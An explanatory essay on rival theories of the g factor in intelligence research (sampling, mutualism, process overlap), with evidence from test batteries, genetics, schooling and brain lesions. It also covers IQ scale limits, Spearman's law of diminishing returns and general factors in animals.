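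- Searching a display for a symbol and searching one's memory for it look like different tasks, yet scores on them correlate highly. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating it backwards look similar but correlate only modestly.
- Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. If every test used bonds from all over the brain, damage should lower all the scores.

Eysenck (1987) also cited studies of reaction time, where the task may be just pressing a button when a light comes on. A defender of Thomson can answer that a task may use many bonds even if it looks simple. But if the only way to count the bonds is to look at the loading, this answer can never be shown to be wrong, and Jensen complained that the theory was too vague to refute directly. Tredoux adds that many problems have steps that depend on earlier steps, so they could not be solved simply by adding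 up the results of independent bonds working in parallel. All this counts heavily against random sampling from a pool of interchangeable parts. It does not show that the tests have a single cause, because other models without one make different assumptions about the parts.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, start from an analogy with lakes. Suppose biologists measure many features of several lakes, such as water quality and the number of species, and find that lakes that do well on one measure tend to do well on the others. This could happen because the plants, animals and water affect one another, so an improvement in one can spread to the rest. The biologists would not have to conclude that the lakes contain different amounts of some general lake factor.

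On this view, called mutualism, mental abilities develop in a similar way. A better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies let people use their memory more efficiently. Language helps reasoning, and reasoning helps people learn language. Van der Maas and colleagues adapt an equation from population biology to describe the growth of each ability:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

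The symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ is a person's present level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ sets the pace of growth.
- Kᵢ is the level at which the ability would stop growing if it received no help. It stands for limited resources, such as the size or speed of the brain systems involved.
- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The sign Σ tells us to add up the help from all the other abilities.

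The part before the plus sign describes an ability that grows on its own. Growth is slow at first, because there is little to build on, then speeds up, and finally stops when xᵢ reaches Kᵢ. The part after the plus sign adds the help from other abilities, which is greater when those abilities are more advanced. Growth ends when the two parts cancel out. Setting the equation to zero and dividing by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ gives the final level:

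xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Take a child with two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, each with a limit of 3, and let both values of M be 0.5. Both abilities end up at 6, since 3 + (0.5 × 6) = 6. Another child, with a limit of 4 for vocabulary but the same limit of 3 for reasoning, reaches 7.3 in vocabulary and 6.7 in reasoning. The second child ends up better at reasoning only because the larger vocabulary helps. If the two limits are unrelated across a large group of children and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 0.8.

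Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities. They drew all the limits independently, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and set every M to a small value, 0.05. The abilities grew to an average of about 12, correlated at about 0.5 and fitted a one-factor model well. Without mutual help, the correlations were close to zero. When they removed the help but let the limits correlate at 0.5, as a common cause might make them do, the pattern of scores was very similar to the one mutualism produced.

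The model also allows some abilities to compete, for example because practising chess takes time from other things. The positive manifold remained when about a fifth of the values of M were negative. When abilities helped each other more within four clusters (0.08) than between them (0.02), the model produced four group factors with a general factor above them, much like the hierarchies psychologists find in real test batteries.

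Jensen's and Eysenck's objections are weaker here, because two abilities can correlate without using any of the same parts. Speed may help a child learn to reason, even if an adult no longer needs much speed to solve a reasoning problem. A later brain injury can then destroy one of these abilities without affecting the other. A narrow ability can also have a high loading, either because it helps many others or because many others help it. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated both cases, and in each the ability with the strongest links had the highest loading.

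The main weakness of mutualism is that nobody has measured most of the links. Sixteen abilities have 240 possible values of M but only 120 correlations, so the model could fit almost anything if researchers were free to choose the values. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that researchers can restrict the values, as they did by making them all equal, and can use experiments to find out which abilities help which. They also concede a difficulty with heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences. Tests with high g loadings tend to be more heritable, and they had to let the genetic contributions to the limits correlate slightly to reproduce this pattern, which moves the model slightly closer to a common cause.

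Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, who proposed process overlap theory, doubt that learning in one field helps much in a distant one. They therefore find mutualism more convincing as an explanation of why similar abilities cluster than of why dissimilar ones correlate. They also object that mutualism predicts correlations among very simple mental tasks in adults, which researchers have not found. This second objection seems weaker, because such tasks usually correlate with IQ at less than 0.3, and two tasks with loadings of 0.3 on a general factor would correlate with each other at only 0.09 even if Spearman were right.

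### Shared bottlenecks

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, return to Thomson's idea that tests share components, but they do not treat the components as interchangeable. Some mental processes deal with only one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others, called executive processes, control attention whatever the material. These include keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and holding back an obvious but wrong answer.

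In one of their examples, people have to continue the series 2, 4, 8 with 9, 12, 14 or 20. Most people think of 16 first, but it is not an option. To find the answer, 14, they have to give up on doubling and look for another rule, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6. Test-makers would classify this as a numerical problem, although the arithmetic is easy and the hard part is letting go of the first idea. A puzzle made of words or shapes can also require people to let go of their first idea.

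Executive processes are used in many kinds of test, while verbal or spatial processes are used in only a few. All the tests therefore correlate, and tests with similar material correlate more strongly. Kovacs and Conway do not think the executive processes form a single ability. They point out that different tests of executive control often correlate weakly and seem to involve different parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. As with the three dice, every pair of tests can share a process without any one process being used in all of them.

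The theory differs most from Thomson's in how the processes combine. In a compensatory model, a person's levels on the various processes add up, so a strength in one makes up for a weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway allow this within a domain, such as verbal or executive processing, but not between domains. A person must meet the demands of every domain that a question involves, and the chance of a correct answer is the product of the separate chances:

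P(correct) = P(domain 1) × P(domain 2) × …

For each domain, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where e is about 2.718 and s is the sum of a(θ − b) over the processes the question requires. θ is the person's level on a process, b is the question's difficulty in that domain, and a is how sharply the chance of success depends on θ. If θ equals b for every process, s is zero and the chance is 0.5.

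Suppose that a vocabulary question has both executive and verbal demands. The chance of a correct answer would be:

| | Verbal chance 0.5 | Verbal chance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive chance 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Executive chance 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

A person in the bottom row cannot do better than 0.3, however good their verbal skills are. Kovacs and Conway call this a bottleneck. Better verbal skills add 36 percentage points in the top row but only 12 in the bottom one. Tests should therefore correlate more strongly among people with weaker executive processes, who fail many different questions for similar reasons. Kovacs and Conway cite studies that found stronger correlations in less able groups, though van der Maas and colleagues report that the finding is inconsistent.

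Experiments on "goal neglect" show how such failures can happen. The psychologist John Duncan and colleagues asked people to watch two streams of letters and digits and to switch sides when a certain sign appeared. Some people ignored the sign, even though they could repeat the instruction afterwards. Nearly everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below the mean on a test of fluid intelligence did this, but few who scored above the mean did.

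Kovacs and Conway simulated test scores from their model, which contains no single general ability, and the scores fitted a hierarchy with a general factor at the top. They compare g to socioeconomic status, which summarises things like income and education but does not produce them. For the same reason, Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe IQ as an index of specific abilities.

They reply to Jensen that a test's loading depends on how much executive control it requires, and a narrow test may require a lot. Repeating digits backwards requires more control than repeating them forwards, which explains why it has the higher loading and why the two tests correlate only modestly. The effect of brain damage depends on whether the damage reaches the systems for executive control.

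In a reply to Kovacs and Conway, the psychologist Phillip Ackerman points to a test that seems not to fit their theory. The Ebbinghaus Completion Test measures verbal fluency and memory. Among college students it correlated at 0.62 with general ability, slightly more than a well-known test of abstract patterns (0.58) or a set of tests of working memory, which require people to hold information in mind while doing something else (0.55). Its correlation with the working-memory tests was 0.39, a little above the 0.34 (0.62 × 0.55) expected if the tests shared nothing except general ability. Kovacs and Conway still need to explain why a test of verbal fluency correlates so strongly with general ability.

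If one executive process were used in every test and accounted for most of the correlations, it would be a common cause, and executive control would be g under another name. The theory is an alternative to a common cause only if several separate processes produce the correlations, so it depends on the evidence that these processes can vary or fail independently.

### What would raise all the scores?

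In Thomson's model, we could not raise every score by improving a single property. With 1,000 bonds, raising one of them by a standard deviation would add only about 0.04 standard deviations to the score on a test that uses half the pool, including that bond, and nothing to the score on a test that does not use it. Raising a random tenth of the bonds by the same amount would add about 2.2 standard deviations on a test that uses half the pool. Someone one standard deviation above average on every bond would score 22 standard deviations above the mean on such a test. Nobody comes near this, because people's independent strengths and weaknesses largely cancel out, but the model allows scores far above the best human ones.

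In the mutualism model, a trained ability falls back to its old level unless its limit or the help it gets from other abilities has changed. In the simulation with 16 abilities, raising one limit by a standard deviation would permanently raise that ability by 0.84 standard deviations and each of the others by 0.14. If the strength of every link, M, rose from 0.05 to 0.06, the average ability would go from 12 to 30. At about 0.067, growth would never stop, which the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction". Van der Maas and colleagues regard unlimited growth as unrealistic, and their values of M were arbitrary. Still, the links could have a large effect on everyone's scores even though they explain none of the differences between people in this simulation, where they are the same for everyone.

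Under process overlap theory, better executive processes would raise scores on many tests at once, but mostly for people whose executive processes are weak. In the vocabulary example, perfect executive control would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.15 to 0.5 for a person whose executive control had been 0.3, but only from 0.45 to 0.5 for a person who started at 0.9. Once executive control was perfect, a person would need better verbal processes to answer more verbal questions and better spatial processes to answer more spatial ones.

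## Is there evidence that g is a real cause?

Sampling theory, mutualism and process overlap theory can all reproduce the correlations that Spearman attributed to a single cause, so more correlations from one test battery won't settle the dispute. Psychologists have therefore studied people who took several batteries, DNA, and how scores change after schooling, training or brain damage.

### Is g more like a temperature or a price index?

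If ten thermometers hang in a room, turning on the heating raises all ten readings, but holding one thermometer in a warm hand raises only that reading. A consumer price index is instead an effect of the prices it combines. It rises when bread or petrol costs more, and raising the index would not make bread more expensive.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues discussed this difference in 2003. If g is like the temperature, it is a latent cause, a hidden property that produces the test scores. If it is like the price index, it is something we calculate from the scores. An index can still be accurate and useful for prediction, so g's ability to predict school results or job performance doesn't show which of the two it is.

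If g is a latent cause, a treatment that raises it by one standard deviation and does nothing else should raise each test score in proportion to the test's loading, by 0.8 standard deviations for a loading of 0.8 and by 0.3 for a loading of 0.3. If g is only an index of the scores, there is no reason to expect this pattern, because an index can rise by the same amount whether ten scores rise a little or one rises a lot.

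Borsboom and colleagues also warned that a factor that accounts for differences between people need not correspond to anything inside one person. In the mutualism simulation, for example, a one-factor model fitted the scores of imaginary people who had no g.

### Do different batteries measure the same g?

If one property affects all the tests, it should hardly matter which tests researchers use to measure it, as long as they use enough different ones. Spearman called this the "indifference of the indicator". *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) checked this with 436 adults from the study of twins reared apart, who had taken 42 tests from three batteries. One battery emphasised verbal knowledge and finding rules, and another shapes and patterns. The third was a Wechsler test, which covers both and mostly asks people to answer in their own words. No task appeared in more than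 one battery.

Johnson and colleagues fitted a hierarchy of factors to each battery, with a g at the top. The correlations between the three g factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. Earlier studies had extracted g from a single set of tests by several methods and found that the results agreed. A theorem about weighted sums of positively correlated scores implies that agreement, but it does not imply that g factors from separate batteries will agree.

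A 2008 follow-up gave five test batteries to 500 Dutch seamen. The g factors from the different batteries correlated at 0.95 or more, except for those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar kinds of pattern puzzle. The lowest correlation was 0.77.

*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* presents these studies as evidence against Thomson's theory of bonds. If g is only the sum of whatever abilities a battery happens to require, the essay argues, different batteries should almost always produce different g factors. But Thomson's theory actually predicts close agreement. Suppose that there are two batteries of ten tests, and that each test uses a random 30 per cent of a large pool of bonds. Any two tests then correlate at about 0.3, whether or not they belong to the same battery, and each has a loading of √0.3, or 0.55, on its own battery's factor. For two tests from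 different batteries,

correlation = (loading of one) × (loading of the other) × (correlation between the two g factors).

Since 0.55 × 0.55 is already 0.3, the correlation between the g factors must be 1. People's total marks on the two batteries would correlate at only 0.81, because totals also include what is specific to each test. This is close to the 0.8 that the essay gives as typical for two IQ tests.

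Under Thomson's theory, the g factors would differ if the batteries drew on different parts of the pool. That could explain the Cattell test's result, but a defender of g could also say that its four similar puzzles measure both g and a knack for that kind of puzzle. The mutualism model also predicts full agreement if every ability helps every other equally. The cross-battery studies therefore show that the g of a broad battery doesn't depend much on the choice of tests, but they don't show what produces g.

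### Can statistics choose between a factor and a network?

In 2019 Kees-Jan Kan, Han van der Maas and Stephen Levine compared a network model with factor models on scores from a Wechsler test for adults. A network model has no g and instead links pairs of tests directly. The strength of a link is the correlation between two tests among people with the same scores on all the other tests. Researchers leave out links that are close to zero. The network fitted better than the models with g, and Kan and colleagues suggested this might be evidence for mutualism.

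It is weak evidence, because the two kinds of model can make identical predictions. If three tests all correlate at 0.5, a single factor with loadings of 0.71 reproduces the correlations exactly. So does a network in which every pair has a link of 0.33. In general, if K tests all correlate at r, a network reproduces the correlations with links of

r / (1 + (K − 2)r).

For ten tests that correlate at 0.3, each link is 0.09. Both models fit every battery of this kind perfectly, so we can't use the fit to determine whether g exists.

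When one model does fit real data better, the reason may have little to do with g. Two tests that both involve copying symbols will correlate more than their loadings suggest. A network model represents this with one stronger link, while a factor model needs an extra factor or an extra correlation between the two tests. Small choices like these can change which model fits better. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) analysed ten tests and found that a general factor with five extra correlations between pairs of tests fitted better than a general factor with four group factors.

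Protzko and Colom (2021) conclude in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability* that measures of fit are not enough to decide between the theories. They recommend testing what each theory implies about causes.

### Do the same genes affect all the tests?

Researchers can estimate a genetic correlation between two tests by comparing the DNA of many thousands of people with their test scores. The correlation is high if the DNA variants that go with better scores on one test also go with better scores on the other. If genes act through a single g, each of these variants should affect all the tests in proportion to the tests' loadings on g. On Thomson's theory, different variants could affect different sets of tests. On the mutualism theory, a variant that improves one ability should affect that ability most and the others less.

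de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, used seven short tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Between 11,263 and 331,679 people had taken each test. The scores had an average correlation of 0.23, but the average genetic correlation was 0.53. A single genetic factor accounted for 58 per cent of the genetic variance. Its share ranged from 9 per cent for reaction time to 95 per cent for Trails-B, in which people connect numbers and letters in alternating order (1, A, 2, B and so on) as fast as they can.

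The size of this genetic factor is not strong evidence for a single cause. We can apply Thomson's formula to DNA variants instead of bonds. If each test depends on a random half of several thousand variants, the genetic correlations will be about 0.5 and one factor will account for half of the genetic variance. De la Fuente and colleagues found a similar share.

Their results for separate regions of the genome are more informative. They found 30 regions associated with genetic g, and checked whether each region's effects on the seven tests followed the pattern of the loadings. Only three of the 30 clearly departed from it. Another 21 regions departed from the pattern but had no significant association with g. One variant in the APOE gene, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease, followed the loadings on most tests but had almost no association with verbal and numerical reasoning, a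 test whose scores hardly change with age in this sample.

Only three of the 30 regions broke the pattern. We might expect more if each variant affected a random half of the tests, so pure random overlap is less plausible. The test is not very severe, because de la Fuente and colleagues set a strict threshold for counting a departure and could have missed smaller ones.

Even genetic variants that affect every test may work through different properties of the brain. One might influence the growth of nerve cells, another their insulation and a third the brain's blood supply. There would then be many general influences and no single g for them to act on. A variant could also raise several limits in the mutualism model, or strengthen the links between abilities. De la Fuente and colleagues accept that their results are "themselves insufficient for determining the causes of the positive manifold".

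Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, added five tests of reading and language to the same seven tests. The genetic factor then accounted for 47 per cent of the genetic variance, and its relation to some of the original tests changed considerably:

| Test | Genetic variance due to genetic g, battery of seven | Genetic variance due to genetic g, battery of twelve |
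|---|---|---|
| Verbal and numerical reasoning | 51% | 85% |
| Trails-B | 95% | 71% |
| Pattern puzzles | 68% | 71% |
| Reaction time | 9% | 7% |

With seven tests, genetic g was closest to Trails-B, and with twelve it was closest to verbal and numerical reasoning. The data on these tests came from the same study both times, so the change comes mainly from the new tests. This is some evidence against the idea that genetic g is one fixed thing, though larger batteries might give more stable results, as they do for ordinary g.

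When Procopio and colleagues removed genetic g from each test, the average genetic correlation fell from 0.45 to −0.07. Subtracting what the tests share must produce roughly this result, so it adds little to the case for a common cause. More surprisingly, common DNA variants still accounted for 13 per cent of the differences in scores on an average test after the correction, compared with 16 per cent before it.

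If genes affect life outcomes through g, those outcomes should also be related to each test in proportion to the test's loading on g. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) examined this for 20 traits outside the test battery. Fifteen were significantly related to genetic g, but the results for educational attainment and ADHD suggested more specific genetic pathways.

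### Do schooling and training raise g?

Schooling raises IQ. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway increased compulsory education from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. Researchers compared more than 100,000 young men from areas that had and had not yet made the change, and estimated that one extra year of school added 3.7 IQ points. The gain could come from a rise in g, which would help on every test, or from improvement only on the tests that schooling prepares people for.

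Ritchie, Bates and Deary tried to separate these possibilities with 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at the age of 11. At about 70 they took ten tests, including story recall, pattern puzzles and copying symbols at speed. Ritchie and colleagues took account of the scores at 11, because able children tend to stay at school longer, and compared three models:

- In Model A, education affects g, and g affects the tests.
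- In Model B, education affects g but also has direct effects on some tests.
- In Model C, education affects only particular tests and has no effect on g.

They compared the models using a score that penalizes each extra link, where lower is better. Model C did best at 53,496, followed by Model B at 53,506 and Model A at 53,515. In Model C, education had direct effects on seven of the ten tests. The largest was on story recall, where one standard deviation more education went with a score 0.15 standard deviations higher. Education had no significant direct effect on the other three tests, which involved holding digits, letters or positions in mind.

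The result favours specific skills, but not decisively. All three models fitted well, and in a check that adjusted each test separately for the score at 11, Model C beat Model B by less than two points. The benefit also reached seven of the ten tests, which makes it fairly general even if it doesn't follow the loadings. Ritchie and colleagues add that an effect on g could have faded in the half-century since the participants left school, and that other differences between those who stayed at school and those who left may have influenced the scores.

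Other findings are mixed. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study in which better schools improved children's mathematics and English but not their processing speed, working memory or reasoning. They also cite a meta-analysis of the Flynn effect, the rise in test scores over the twentieth century, which found smaller gains on tests with higher g loadings. But a British reform that kept pupils in school for an extra year from 1947 seems to have left them with better memory and executive function about 55 years later. PsyPost's *Formal schooling boosts executive functions beyond natural maturation* describes a review of studies that compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. Among children of nearly the same age, those who had started school earlier had better executive functions. Under process overlap theory, such improvements should help on many different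 tests.

Training studies address the same question on a smaller scale. People who practise working-memory tasks get better at those tasks and at similar ones. But a 2013 review that Ritchie and colleagues cite found no general improvement in less similar skills such as reasoning and arithmetic, though a later review of older adults was more favourable. If working memory were g, or the main limit on performance in other tests, a real improvement in it should have improved those skills too. However, the training may only have taught people tricks for particular tasks, without improving working memory itself.

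Score gains from schooling and training don't necessarily count against g as a cause. Schooling and training may raise some scores without changing the property behind them, as a warm hand on a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. If so, the gains aren't evidence that the property exists either.

These results do not rule out mutualism either. In the simulation with 16 abilities, a lasting gain in one ability raised each of the others by a sixth as much. At that ratio, the 0.15 gain in story recall would come with a gain of about 0.025 standard deviations on any other test, which is too small to detect reliably in a study of 1,091 people.

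### Does brain damage impair every ability?

A stroke can destroy one part of the brain and leave the rest intact. The theories predict different consequences:

- If g depends on one brain system, damage to that system should lower all the scores, and damage elsewhere should lower only some.
- If g is a property of the whole brain, such as the quality of its nerve cells, a small injury should have little effect on it wherever it occurs.
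- If each test uses bonds scattered at random through the brain, any injury should lower all the scores a little, and larger injuries should lower them more.
- If process overlap theory is right, damage to the systems for executive control should lower many scores, and damage to a verbal or spatial system should lower fewer.

In *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), Jan Gläscher and colleagues mapped the brain injuries of 241 patients. They estimated each patient's g from a range of tests and looked for places where damage went with low g. These places formed a limited network in the frontal and parietal lobes, at the front and upper back of the brain. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, quoted by Caltech, said that g could have depended on the whole brain instead. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues found in 80 patients that damage predicted a loss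 of fluid intelligence only when it was in particular frontal and parietal regions.

In *Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability* (2020), Mark Bowren and colleagues mapped how the location of brain damage related to g in 402 patients, then used the map to estimate g in 101 others who had recently had a stroke. The estimates correlated with the patients' actual g at 0.42, so the location of the damage predicted about 18 per cent of the variance in their g. In the study's data, g was also statistically indistinguishable from working memory.

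These studies are hard to reconcile with bonds scattered at random through the brain, but they don't show that the network contains a single property called g. A patient's g score is calculated from their test scores, so it falls whenever an injury lowers several of those scores, whatever the reason. The frontal and parietal regions might contain one general system, or several executive processes that many tests require.

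*Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026) separated g from narrower abilities in 473 patients, using a bifactor model in which each test depends directly on g and on a narrower ability unrelated to g. Low g was associated mainly with damage to the left side of the brain. With g removed, the maps for language, memory, processing speed and visuospatial ability resembled one another less. Two patients had similarly low visuospatial scores for different reasons. One had a right-sided injury and average g, while the other had a left-sided injury, low g and no specific visuospatial problem.

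We would expect this if g and visuospatial ability were separate causes. However, the bifactor model assumes that the two are unrelated, which makes separate maps easier to find. Sozer and colleagues also leave open the possibility that g involves the left side because so many tests require language, although about half of their tests were visual.

Protzko and Colom reviewed research on injuries to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and concluded that they impair some abilities but not all. They think this supports bifactor models and perhaps one version of Thomson's theory, and counts against mutualism and process overlap theory. They seem to overstate the case against the last two, because mutualism concerns how abilities grow, and process overlap theory predicts wide deficits only from damage to the executive systems.

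Vocabulary is hard to explain with a simple version of g. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, vocabulary tests had g loadings of 0.81 and 0.82, higher than the 0.67 for Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract patterns. But Sozer and colleagues left accumulated knowledge out of their maps because it largely survives brain damage. If vocabulary scores depended on a person's present g, an injury that lowered g should lower them too. Defenders can reply that g helped the person learn the words years earlier. This is plausible, but it makes g more a cause of learning than of present performance. It also brings the theory closer to mutualism, which explains adult scores by how abilities developed.

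### How strong is the case for a single cause?

Defenders of g base their case on these findings taken together. People get nearly the same g whichever broad battery of tests they take. Many of the same genes affect very different tests, and damage to a limited set of brain regions lowers scores on many of them. Schooling seems able to raise IQ without raising g, which would be strange if g were just an average of the scores. Defenders think it simpler to explain all these findings with one cause, though a rival theory can explain each separately. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* calls g "the central, genetically rooted source of individual differences in cognitive abilities", and says that much of the psychologist Arthur Jensen's 1998 book *The g Factor* consists of such evidence.

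The simplicity of a single cause would be a stronger argument if defenders could say what that cause is. Working memory is a candidate, but training it has not reliably improved reasoning. A network of frontal and parietal brain regions is another, but a network can carry out several processes. The genetic evidence points to at least 30 regions of the genome, and there is no sign yet that they all act on the same property.

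There is strong evidence that g is a stable dimension of human differences and not an accident of test design. There is also good evidence that some genetic and neural influences affect many abilities at once, so it is very unlikely that every ability develops independently. The evidence that a single property produces most of g is much weaker, because several general influences, together with abilities that help one another grow, would explain the findings about as well. A treatment that raised scores on all kinds of tests in proportion to their g loadings would be much better evidence for a single cause, but neither schooling nor working-memory training has been shown to do that.

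## Does the human general factor extend beyond humans?

Even if a single property of the brain did produce g, it might not explain why people do better than chimpanzees, or what would make a machine do better than people. We can write a person's mark on a test as

mark = part that everyone shares + effect of g + specific part.

Spearman's equation leaves out the ability that people share, because correlations depend only on how people differ. That shared ability could add a thousand marks to everyone's score while a high g adds only ten. For example, nearly every child learns to speak, and no chimpanzee learns a language as children do. The ability to learn a language this way must account for much of the gap between the two species, but it adds almost nothing to g because almost everyone has it.

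Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, makes the point with a comparison to flight. People trying to build the first aircraft needed to know how birds stay in the air. They would have learned little by measuring how pigeons differ in speed and turning and extracting a "Fly-Q" from the results. The best pigeons might be younger or better fed, and wings would not show up in the factor because every pigeon has them. Yudkowsky counts g as slight evidence that minds can have a general ability, but he finds the comparison between species much more persuasive, because humans can both land probes on Mars and prove Fermat's Last Theorem, while chimpanzees can do neither.

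According to the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, psychologists use the word "intelligence" both for abilities that all humans share and for differences between people, and g belongs to the second use. He thinks people confuse the two when they picture a superintelligence as something like a person with an IQ of 900.

A large g does not show that the members of a group have broad abilities. If some pocket calculators in a box had failing batteries, those calculators would do worse at addition, multiplication and square roots. Their scores would then have a strong general factor, even though none of the calculators can do anything but arithmetic. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes this distinction, describing g as a feature of a population sample that doesn't measure how general any one member is.

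### Where the IQ scale ends

A score of 900 is also a problem on the IQ scale because scores are based on rank, so each one corresponds to a degree of rarity.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People who score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion |

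On the IQ scale, the highest score among people alive today would be about 195, and among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived it would be only about 201. An IQ of 900 would be the top score in a population of about 10⁶²⁰, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Real tests reach their limit much earlier, since a reference group of 2,000 people would include only about three with scores above 145.

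"Twice as intelligent" has no meaning on a scale of ranks, and counting correct answers would not give it one. Suppose one person solves 30 puzzles and another solves 90, three times as many. If we added 100 easy puzzles that both could solve, the totals would be 130 and 190, and the second person's total would be less than one and a half times the first's.

Psychologists have a more refined method, item response theory, which estimates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions they answer correctly. But as *General intelligence disentangled* points out, these estimates are still relative to the population used to calculate them, and can't properly be compared with estimates from another population, even on the same tests.

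### Do tests correlate less among high scorers?

If g is to be useful for describing minds above the human range, it should at least explain test scores as well near the top of that range as near the bottom. Spearman suspected that it does not. In 1927 he compared 78 children of ordinary ability with 22 who had intellectual disabilities. The average correlation between tests was 0.47 in the first group and 0.78 in the second. He called this weakening of correlations at higher ability the law of diminishing returns.

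The difference is smaller in less extreme groups. Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021), in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, describe a 1996 study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by Ian Deary and colleagues, who divided the children into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test, then applied PCA to seven other tests. The first component captured 36.2 per cent of the variance among the high scorers and 43.6 per cent among the low scorers, which implies mean correlations between the tests of at most 0.26 and 0.34. When Deary and colleagues divided the children by spatial or numerical ability instead, the gap in variance captured was between five and seven percentage points.

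Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies from a hundred years of research. On average, both the correlations and the g loadings fell as ability rose, and the size of the effect hardly changed over the century. But Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, note that only a little more than half of the individual studies directly confirmed the law. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, found that among British twins aged 7, 9 and 10, the first component was always larger in the less able half, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

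Several things could produce the pattern without any change in how the mind works:

- Some tests are too easy for able people. If most of them get nearly full marks, their scores hardly differ, and what differences remain are mostly luck. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, object that studies in favour of the law tended to use tests of this kind and to compare everyone else with people whose IQs were below 78.
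- Someone who is ill, bored or confused by the instructions is likely to do badly on every test that day. This adds to the correlations among low scorers. In a simulation, Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, showed that such disturbances can make g look stronger at the bottom.
- The result depends on how a test spaces its scores. Korneev and colleagues analysed the scores of about 11,000 recruits to military schools, along with three sets of artificial data. They had built the law into one of these, while the others merely had too many easy questions or an unrepresentative set of people. The method they tried, a modern form of factor analysis, could not clearly tell them apart.

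Sorjonen and colleagues tested the law by looking for two signs that statisticians now recommend, in intelligence tests as well as in reaction times, Olympic decathlon results and people's yearly incomes. Both signs depended on whether people with high averages had more or less variable scores, whatever the scores measured. When one sign appeared, the other tended not to, and both appeared together in only about 1 per cent of the subsamples. This could explain why newer methods often fail to confirm the law, but it also makes those failures weak evidence against the law.

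Another modern test, which *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* describes, adds the square of g to Spearman's equation and checks whether its weight is negative. With invented numbers, the equation might be

score = 0.7g − 0.05g² + specific part.

One more unit of g then raises the score by about 0.9 for someone two standard deviations below the mean, 0.7 for someone at the mean and 0.5 for someone two above it. At seven standard deviations above the mean it adds nothing, and beyond that it lowers the score. That last prediction isn't credible, because it extrapolates a curve fitted to ordinary people to a range with no people in it. Extrapolating a straight line that far would be no more reliable.

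Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Is Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?*, writes that the pattern looks as if the power of general intelligence were saturated. Process overlap theory would explain this by a bottleneck that stops mattering once executive control is good enough, so that able people differ mainly in their special skills. If so, minds further up the range should have more uneven abilities, and a single number should describe them less well. The evidence is too weak to establish this. The data probably do show the trend on average, but it is small, and researchers have not ruled out that it comes from tests that were too easy or from test-takers having a bad day.

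### General factors in mice, monkeys and dogs

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed attempts to find a general factor like human g in other animals. Most of the evidence comes from mice. In the standard battery, mice learn to link a sound or place with a shock, avoid a shock by acting, find their way through a maze, tell smells apart and swim to a hidden platform. The first principal component usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and mice that score high on it also do better on tests of attention, working memory and simple reasoning.

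Although the share is close to the human figure, it comes from only five tests. Five unrelated tests would give 20 per cent, and a share of 30 to 40 per cent requires a mean correlation of only about 0.13 to 0.25. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) found a similar average of 0.185 across 555 correlations between animals' scores on different mental tasks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They consider this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals, and warn that PCA can produce spurious results when researchers apply it wrongly. Still, the average is clearly above zero and isn't far below the 0.23 for the seven short tests in UK Biobank. Chance strongly affects scores on brief tests, which lowers correlations in any species.

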